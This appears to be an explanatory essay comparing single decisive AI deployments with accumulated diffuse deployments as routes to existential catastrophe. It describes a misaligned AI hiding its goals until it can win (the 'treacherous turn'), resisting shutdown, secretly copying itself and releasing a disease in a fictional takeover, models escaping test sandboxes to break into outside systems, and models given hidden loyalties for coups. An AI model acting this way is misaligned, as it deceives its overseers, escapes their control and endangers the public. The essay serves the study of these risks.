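# Single decisive AI deployments and accumulated diffuse deployments as routes to catastrophe

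## What the two routes are and how they differ

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how bad the outcome could be and how it would come about. Some expect that any catastrophe would come from one very powerful system. Others expect harm to build up over years from many ordinary systems, none of which could do much damage alone.

In one route, a company trains a model that plans, programs and persuades far better than the company's staff. The company keeps the model in-house and sets it to work on its own research. The model does well, and nobody notices that the goals it picked up in training differ from the ones the engineers meant to give it. Within weeks it has copied itself onto outside machines and gained money and human helpers, and when people try to switch it off, they can't.

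In an example of the diffuse route, banks, police forces, newsrooms and ministries spend fifteen years handing one task after another to thousands of AI products from dozens of suppliers, none of which is decisive on its own. Most of the products work. But people lose paid work, and with it some of their leverage over employers and governments, and voters can no longer tell real footage from fake. Then there is a financial crash that the society could have recovered from before these changes, but now it does not recover.

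Deployment means putting an AI system to use, either by releasing it to the public or by using it inside the company that built it. The second kind, called internal deployment, often begins before public release or happens without one. The engineers in the laboratory story deployed their model in this sense, even though the public never saw it. On the decisive route, deploying one system is enough to cause a catastrophe, while on the diffuse route, harm builds up across many deployments, none of which would be enough alone.

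In the story of the banks and ministries, one particular product may well have set off the catastrophe, but its deployment was not sufficient by itself, and so not decisive, because the product would have done no great harm without the thousands before it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), uses financial crises as the model for risk that accumulates in this way. Decades of deregulation let banks hold less and less cash. For a long time nothing went wrong, since a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules. Past a tipping point, a shock could bring down the system through a weakness that no single bank had created. Her model for decisive risk is nuclear war, which a few people with central control over the weapons could start on purpose.

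The model in the laboratory story is an AI agent, a system that pursues goals on its own. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* opens with the argument that people will build such agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them competent enough to take control of the future. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that differ from what its developers or users want. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The developer therefore cannot recall it. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human-level ability to AI of far greater ability, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens.

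### What makes a catastrophe existential

"Catastrophe" on its own loosely means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the world recovered within a century. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and also gives the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts such outcomes by what becomes permanent, which might be a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form.

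Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone, though a simpler test, is too narrow, because people who study these risks also worry about other outcomes that would be about as bad. One of her examples is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Vredenburgh would also count a world in which AI systems compete with people for resources and leave them alive but, on average, with miserable lives. The choice of test affects how the routes compare, because some versions of the diffuse route end with people alive but no longer in charge. If only extinction counted, defenders of those versions would also have to show that this loss of control leads to extinction.

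If an existential catastrophe must be permanent, it is hard to tell when one has happened. Greaves points out that someone living just after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last. If the regime fell fifty years later, the takeover would not count as an existential catastrophe on a definition based on actual results. One remedy she discusses is to define the term by the loss of expected value (the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities), so that a takeover can be classified before anyone knows whether it will last. The problem is probably worse on the diffuse route, because there may be no takeover from which to date the loss, and for a long time each step looks reversible.

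### Where the vocabulary comes from

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which gave the two routes their usual names, traces the fear of one overwhelming machine from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing to Bostrom. In 2002 Bostrom warned that people might give the first superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, a mistaken goal that led it to annihilate them.

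In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019), who researches how to prevent misalignment, described the stereotype of an AI catastrophe as a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought real failure would probably look different, and sketched two alternatives in a world that already uses AI widely. In the "whimper", people slowly lose their influence over events to systems that are very good at hitting measurable targets. In the "bang", systems that seek influence behave well until a shock sets off a cascade of failures. But he wrote that something closer to the stereotype becomes likely if takeoff is fast enough, with the same basic problems arising inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

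In a 2020 passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord takes catastrophe in the usual sense of "a single decisive event", as opposed to several events that are bad in total, and calls an existential catastrophe "the point where we failed". Kasirzadeh reads this as a view about sudden, cataclysmic events, but Ord's other remarks, several of which Convergence Analysis collects, suggest a weaker reading. He dates a climate catastrophe to the moment when disaster becomes all but inevitable, even if the damage arrives much later. He also thinks that irrevocably giving up further technological progress could be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, where nobody suffers immediately but the harm to the child's future may already be done. On that reading, "decisive" means something close to "irreversible", and a slow process could pass its decisive moment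 without anyone noticing.

Kasirzadeh posted her article in 2024, and *Philosophical Studies* later accepted it. On her "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligence causes "abrupt large-scale events" that end in extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, risk builds through "a series of lower-severity disruptions" that wear down a society's resilience, its capacity to absorb damage and recover, "until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse". She notes that Ord had already contrasted nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, with climate change, which builds up from everyone's small choices, and she writes that nobody had made the point about existential risk from AI. That claim seems too strong if informal writing counts, since Christiano's whimper is a clear case of harm that builds up. Her article did add a definition, and an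 argument that the harms people usually file under AI ethics, such as surveillance and misinformation, can be part of the causal chain that leads to existential catastrophe.

The decisive and diffuse routes are somewhat broader than her two hypotheses. Her accumulative hypothesis ends in a collapse set off by a trigger, but the diffuse route also includes Christiano's whimper, which has neither a trigger nor a collapse. Her decisive hypothesis specifies a superintelligence and an abrupt event, while the decisive route requires only that one deployment be enough to cause a catastrophe.

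### Four distinctions that the contrast runs together

In the laboratory story, one system with abilities far beyond human acts within weeks. In the story of the banks and ministries, many systems without such abilities act over a much longer period, and nobody wanted the outcome. Each of these features can vary without the others changing.

Many AI systems can fail as suddenly as one, as in Christiano's "bang" scenario. In that scenario, AI systems do much of society's work, and society could no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many deployments fail at once from a shared cause. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few systems misbehave. The disturbance pushes others into conditions unlike those of their training, and those fail too. Society's dependence on the systems grew over years, but the breakdown could be quick. The number of systems also depends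 on how they are counted. If a developer runs a million copies of one model at the same time, they are one system to whoever could retrain the model and a million to the offices that rely on them.

A catastrophe caused suddenly by one system can still result from risk that built up gradually. Vredenburgh observes that a decisive risk may itself accumulate, because each choice to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds a little to the total probability of extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a hundred successive models carried an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. No single decision would look reckless, and a regulator watching for mounting damage would see none until the disaster.

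A decisive system need not be generally intelligent. Kasirzadeh notes that her account of decisive risk would apply equally to a narrow AI with one extremely dangerous ability. One example would be a program that could only design pathogens, if a single release let someone make and spread a disease that no defence could stop. AI Impacts lists two replies to arguments of this kind: developing a catastrophic technology does not make its use highly likely, and technologies lethal enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. Systems on the diffuse route can also become highly capable, as in Christiano's "whimper" scenario, where AI systems eventually outmatch human reasoning altogether. If deployments on that route are called "moderate", the word must therefore refer to the harm each could do alone, not to the system's capability.

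Dividing the cases by intention gives yet another grouping. Vredenburgh ties decisive risk to agents who act intentionally and hold central control, which fits nuclear war. It fits less neatly with Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, retold by Kasirzadeh, in which a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible realizes that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain atoms it could use. The superintelligence intends to get rid of people, though nobody intended to build a machine that would. If the system instead perfectly obeyed a small group that wanted to rule the world, one deployment would still be enough, but the harm would be exactly what its users asked for. AI Impacts treats the danger from human aims as a separate argument from the danger of misaligned agents, with good reason, since completely solving misalignment would not reduce the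 danger from human aims. The harm that builds up on the diffuse route may likewise come partly from deliberate propagandists and partly from well-meaning competitors whose best strategies are risky for everyone.

### What the dispute turns on

People disagree about whether a single AI deployment could cause a catastrophe, and whether many deployments, each insufficient alone, could together cause one. Much depends on takeoff speed. Christiano expected broad deployment to become less likely the faster AI improves, and the diffuse route largely depends on broad deployment. It also matters whether one developer can get so far ahead that no other system matches its own. Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals and opposition.

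Other questions concern the society where the systems are deployed. One is whether many deployments would fail separately, in which case the ones still working may contain the damage, or share a weakness and may all fail at once. Another is whether societies notice gradual harm in time to repair it, or whether the harm weakens the institutions that would repair it. The answers matter for policy because Kasirzadeh proposes a different remedy for each kind of risk. She wants both central controls on advanced AI development, similar to those on nuclear weapons, for decisive risk and a network of bodies that monitor many sectors and share their findings for accumulative risk. How much effort each remedy deserves depends on which route is more likely and on whether either remedy would catch the danger in time.

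## The case that one deployment can be enough

Nick Bostrom gave the argument for the decisive route its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, put it more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has four premises:

1. An AI system gains capabilities that no defender can match.
2. The system has harmful goals, or the people who control it do.
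3. The system can act before anyone mounts an effective response.
4. Nobody can undo the result.

If all four are true of one system, putting that system to use is enough for an existential catastrophe.

A system that meets the first premise has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The advantage is relative, so a system could lose it when a competitor catches up. The system also does not need to be better than people at everything. If skill at designing pathogens were enough for a takeover, even excellent defences against hacking would not prevent one.

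The premises must all be true, so someone can find each one plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if there are four premises and each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of catastrophe is about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, asks instead how humanity might survive. The science could stall, or the world could ban the research. Very powerful systems could have goals that leave people alone, or people could reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. Any one of these would be enough, and the paper asks optimists to say which they are relying on. That is a fair demand, though it does not make the premises any more likely. As before, four safeguards that each fail half the time would all fail together about 6% of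 the time if the failures were independent. They may not be, because a race between companies could defeat a ban and also rush the work on goals and oversight.

### Takeover by a misaligned system

In this version, the system itself has the harmful goals. Bostrom bases his case for expecting such goals on two theses, which Kasirzadeh restates. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals. In an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a system whose only task is to prove a mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

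In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a system able to outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals, whereas a system that never questions a foolish goal is only skilled at achieving goals. Defenders can reply that a system might reflect on its goal and find no reason, by its own standards, to change it. That reply seems right, but it shows only that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, not that real systems will have bad ones.

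Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply that step by pointing to how developers build AI. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, not by writing its goals in code, and many different goals could produce the same scores. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add two reasons to expect conflict once an AI system's goals differ from people's. Resources are scarce, and people plan to keep AI systems under control, which a system with other goals has reason to resist.

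Bostrom then describes how a takeover might go. Researchers build a system that can improve itself. At some point it becomes better at AI research than they are, and each improvement speeds up the next. It uses this ability to get better at hacking, persuasion, strategy and making money. While people can still stop it, it behaves well, because bad behaviour would lead them to retrain it or shut it down. It acts openly only once it expects to win. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, since a safe system and a patient dangerous one would both pass.

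Current models sometimes attack things nobody asked them to attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this more often in simulations than the company's earlier models. The attacks went through the supply chain, meaning the outside software and services that a target relies on. This is evidence that a capable model may ignore limits its operators set. It is only weak evidence of a hidden long-term plan, because a system biding its time would presumably have avoided such conspicuous behaviour.

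### The first critical attempt

Engineers normally learn from failure: when a bridge falls down, they find out why and build the next one better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't rely on this for an AI capable of taking over, because they can study failures only in systems too weak to do so. Sooner or later they will run the first system that could take over if it tried, and everything they know about its behaviour will come from situations in which takeover was impossible. If their methods fail on that system, nobody will be in a position to try again.

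The claim is compatible with thousands of earlier attempts at alignment, because "first" refers to the first attempt at which failure is fatal. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't reach the probe to repair it after launch, and agencies have lost probes to mistakes that the tests missed. The book also draws on computer security, where one rare flaw is enough to defeat a system because a clever opponent is looking for it.

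In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of the argument. He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the idea that people can learn little about alignment from experiments and failures before then. The disagreement is over how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. If capabilities grow in small steps, people can learn a good deal about the next model by testing the current one, and trusted weaker models can help monitor stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system's incentives change once it becomes able to take over, even when its abilities grow smoothly.

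A failed takeover attempt might also provide a very clear warning. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months has a reason to act early, even if its odds are poor. But nobody can count on getting such a warning, and people would still have to act on it. Catching most attempts doesn't solve the problem either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that oversight has to become more reliable as systems become more powerful, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make it. A monitor that stops 99 attempts in 100 would be good protection against shoplifting but poor protection against a takeover, which needs to succeed only once.

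Another common objection is that physical action takes time. Software can't do physical work on its own, and it depends on power stations and chip factories that people run. A system that killed everyone in its first week would probably cause its own shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this in the fictional takeover at the centre of their book. Their AI copies itself in secret, earns money, recruits human helpers and releases a disease, then keeps the survivors working until machines can replace them. The takeover lasts far longer than a week, but people never get an effective chance to stop it. This answers the objection, but a longer plan has more steps that someone might notice, and it gives other developers time to catch up.

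One objection is that if several companies have models of similar strength, the others might resist one that turned on humanity. Bostrom thought a single project could pull far enough ahead to prevent this if takeoff was fast. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that the rivals may be misaligned too, and could strike a bargain with each other that leaves people out. The objection therefore succeeds only if the rivals are close behind and on humanity's side. Even then, they would have to defend people within the law, while the attacker could steal money and computers.

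### Misuse by an attacker

An AI system that follows instructions can still cause a disaster if its user asks it to. Most of the direct evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns this kind of misuse, and it comes from cyberattacks and biology.

The AI Security Institute reports its latest cyber result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier test networks. The designers left a weak route into the earlier networks for models to find, but planted none in Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five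 hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Progress has been fast. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a much weaker network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The institute spent five months building the harder network and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the Astra models beat it the first time the institute used it.

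Thesis9 lists the test's limits: the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network or responding, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than the designers intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The result therefore shows that a model can find and combine weaknesses that nobody planted, but not that it could evade an alert defender or keep its access after being detected. The institute regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

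Tests on real software point the same way but also show limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the security firm's easy challenges and 39% of its hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier. OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI puts both Astra models in this category, and the institute says its results support the rating. Models with this ability are seriously dangerous, but still well short of an attacker that no defender can match.

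Meanwhile, real defenders are adapting. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can help defenders more than attackers. By September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. But the same article quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In early November the agency's head said more than a thousand flaws had been patched the month before in the core of Linux, a widely used operating system. But he still saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

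*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by the end of November the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers often used cheap open-weight models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. So far, then, AI has mostly made familiar attacks more common, faster and cheaper, against organisations that neglect basic security. That looks more like the diffuse route than the decisive one.

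Defenders may not have long to prepare for worse attacks. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, though it cautioned that they might not match the best models' latest gains as quickly. Once an open-weight model has these abilities, users can remove its safeguards. But a cyberattack alone fits poorly with the premise that nobody can undo the result, because people can rebuild networks even after a blackout that kills many. To cause an existential catastrophe, the attack would probably have to lead to something else, such as a nuclear war, or help a misaligned system escape.

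A pathogen fits that premise better, because it spreads by itself and nobody can recall it after release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds to classify their chemical and biological abilities. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about where Claude Mythos 5.1 fell on both thresholds, "with some uncertainty".

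Two consecutive models so near the higher threshold are a reason for concern, although in both cases a company was judging its own product. Anthropic acted on this concern by launching Claude Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology questions, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins.

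Capability in a test is different from success in a laboratory, which one experiment measured directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do real laboratory work with or without help from AI models. Both groups could use the internet. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

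Random assignment in a real laboratory makes this better evidence than any quiz. But it covers only beginners using models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models released a year later or about trained scientists in a state programme, the well-resourced attackers Anthropic had in mind. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue that there is little reason for comfort even about beginners. These scientists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, say that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, which people can learn. The low completion rates in both groups do suggest that such skills were still a real obstacle for most novices in 2025, and the dispute is over how long that will last.

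The objection about physical time is stronger for pathogens than for cyberattacks. Someone has to make and release the pathogen, and people can isolate themselves and develop vaccines while it spreads. To kill everyone, it would also have to reach remote islands and other isolated groups. A single misuse of AI could plausibly cause a global catastrophe with millions of deaths. It is much less certain that one could cause an existential catastrophe, and none of these tests measures that possibility.

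### Seizure of power by a small group

People who want to seize a country have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and coups fail when enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey no one else. The leader of an AI company, or someone who tampers with its training, might give a model a hidden loyalty, and the model might then spread through a government and army that believe it serves them. If that model also helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and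 weapons design, which would give those people the decisive strategic advantage.

This version needs no unusual assumption about harmful goals, since many people in history have wanted absolute power. The danger would remain even if misalignment were solved, and misalignment could make it worse. A leader who lets AI systems carry out a coup must trust them completely, because no human force would remain that could overrule them. If the systems turned out to be misaligned, the leader would have given them control of the state.

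It is harder to say whether a coup of this kind would be permanent. Past dictatorships have fallen when the ruler died, the guards changed sides or the economy failed. Defenders of the argument answer that AI guards would not change sides, that AI surveillance could stop opposition from forming, and that AI systems could keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. These answers are plausible but untested. If the group took over only one country, others would remain, some with advanced AI of their own. The coup would be an existential catastrophe only if it gave the group lasting control over the world, or over enough of it to ruin humanity's prospects.

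Opponents at home would have AI too, but it would help them less if the plotters controlled the best systems, and secret loyalties could turn the opponents' own systems against them. Armies are slow to adopt new technology, which may delay a coup that depends on replacing soldiers with AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that institutions use that time to train systems to refuse to help with coups, check models for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among several bodies so that no small group has them alone.

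### Why the decisive deployment may be internal

Just before public release is a natural time to check a model. That may be early enough to guard against an outside attacker who needs a public product, but it may be too late to guard against a misaligned system or a group of insiders.

A company has its newest model before anyone else does and can immediately use it for programming and AI research. That work gives the model access to valuable computers, and perhaps to the code that will train its successor. Staff may also run versions with weaker safeguards for testing. If a misaligned system were capable enough to escape or to plant its goals in the next model, it could do so in the first weeks of internal deployment. A company leader with sole access to a powerful system could also use it in secret, and would have a reason to delay its release.

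Part of this has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, though OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

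These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its release and that a barrier around a test can fail, though none involved an attempt to take power and the companies recovered. The models involved were weaker than those that followed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra while the model was still unreleased. A dangerous capability can therefore exist inside a company for some time before the public can use it.

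Outside testers may also see a model only shortly before release. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. Testing this late can still lead a company to tighten the safeguards on the public version, but it cannot prevent anything the model did earlier, while staff were using it.

Internal deployment also has advantages for defenders. The developer controls the computers and can record everything the model does. A model used only by staff does not have robots, a role in government or millions of users to persuade, so it would have to escape or recruit help before it could do much. But these advantages last only while the model stays inside and the people in charge want to stop it. A check meant to prevent a decisive deployment would therefore have to come before the model gets access to the company's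 research and networks.

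## The case that harm builds up across many deployments

Checking each model before staff start to use it would do little about harm that no single model causes. Such harm can end in a collapse, as in the story of the banks and ministries, or in a slow loss of human influence, as in Christiano's "whimper". People often treat the two as the same, but they might not notice a loss of influence as they would a collapse, because the shops could be full and elections could still take place.

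### How damage could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh explains the path to collapse with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. The same approach helps explain how one failed power station can black out a region. She divides the path to collapse into four steps.

The process starts with a perturbation, a local disturbance such as a software bug in one AI model. The disturbance then propagates because other systems rely on the faulty model's output. It is amplified if each system that builds on the error makes it larger, or if the effects return to their source and start another round. In one of her examples, a government watches its citizens more closely, the citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, the whole system may reach a threshold where a small push changes it abruptly. She compares this to glass that holds under rising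 pressure until it shatters.

These steps could also describe a brief fall in the stock market. They threaten civilisation only if the damage outlasts each disturbance and makes the next one harder to absorb. Kasirzadeh draws the process as a zigzag, in which societies partly recover from each disruption but become more fragile over time.

How quickly a society repairs damage can determine whether it survives a shock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new disruptions add 3 points of damage each year, repairs remove 20% of the existing damage each year, and the society collapses at 100 points. Damage levels off at 15 points, where repairs match the new harm. If repairs remove only 5% a year, it levels off at 60. A shock that adds 50 points would bring the first society to 65 and the second to 110, past the point of collapse. AI could therefore do some of its worst damage by slowing repairs,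 for example if convincing fakes led people to ignore emergency announcements.

### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a thought experiment she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

In her version of 2040, personalised propaganda and convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into smart refrigerators and mirrors, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance is almost as common in democracies as in authoritarian states, and people censor themselves. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States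 and China lead rival economic blocs, and smaller countries must join one or risk isolation.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small faults in AI systems grow into failures in healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, regional conflicts become larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

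The scenario is useful because it connects harms that people usually study separately. Mass unemployment and online propaganda are each survivable, but a country with both will find it harder to keep order in a blackout. The trigger is less convincing, because a coordinated attack on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. In theory, a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile one. The scenario is a case of accumulated harm only if a society without the earlier damage would have recovered. Recovery from a blackout is plausible, but a hypothetical scenario can't establish that it would happen.

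Kasirzadeh names three differences between this path and a takeover by one superintelligence. First, the harm starts with many AI systems that each have local effects, rather than with one system. Second, it spreads through particular clusters, such as finance or the news media, whereas a superintelligence could reach almost every part of society. Third, separate disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to correct itself, whereas a superintelligence would use each gain to make the next one, with nothing to hold it back.

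Defenders also have a chance to contain harm that spreads through clusters. If trouble in finance can reach hospitals through only a few connections, people can protect or cut those connections. This would help less if banks and hospitals relied on the same faulty model.

### Would a collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh argues that a collapse in one region or sector could quickly become global, because the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. She is replying to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived.

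Her reply explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would last. COVID-19 is an awkward example because economies and supply chains largely recovered. A global collapse would be harder to recover from because no intact neighbour could send help, but survivors would still have books, tools and farmland, and they would know that an industrial society is possible. Defenders of the argument have to add something that would prevent recovery, such as an engineered disease, or AI systems that outlast the crash and resist human control, as in Christiano's "bang". Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis that is much easier to defend, in which accumulated harm leads to a catastrophe that need not be existential.

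Another objection is that the model is too complex to use, because nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because a model that includes the connections between harms can show people what to monitor, such as compounding effects and early signs of instability. She suggests testing the idea with computer simulations.

But Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds lie and which signals would warn of them. Until someone answers those questions, the model can help people look for dangerous connections but can't show how close a society is to collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think her accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. That's a fair reply to people who ignore the accumulative one, but it isn't evidence that the two are equally likely.

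### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if institutions keep running and no AI system plots to seize power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
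2. People keep these systems on their side explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, people will have less control over them, both explicit and implicit.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
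5. Trouble in one system can make another worse, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If many systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on implicit control, which works without anyone intending it. A café owner sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone pays them to work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, companies would stop paying most people wages, and those without other income would also lose their influence as customers.

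The historical evidence is mixed on whether being needed protects people. Slave owners depended heavily on enslaved workers, who gained few rights from it because their owners punished them for refusing to work. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need. It still limits abuse, though, because even a brutal regime needs enough living people to run it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove that limit.

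They apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now create and spread ideas too. A small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it gives only a limited idea of what a culture run by machines might be like.

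Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools help artists from these cultures make and share more work than before, but the cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop maintaining essential supply chains to pursue more profitable business.

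Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival directly. Kulveit and colleagues count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss too, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it chose. But *Gradual disempowerment*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society managed well by benevolent AI systems. Its greater concern is that people might hand over control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse. Whether relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on how much it matters that people make their own choices, and not just that they live well.

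### A state that lives on AI profits

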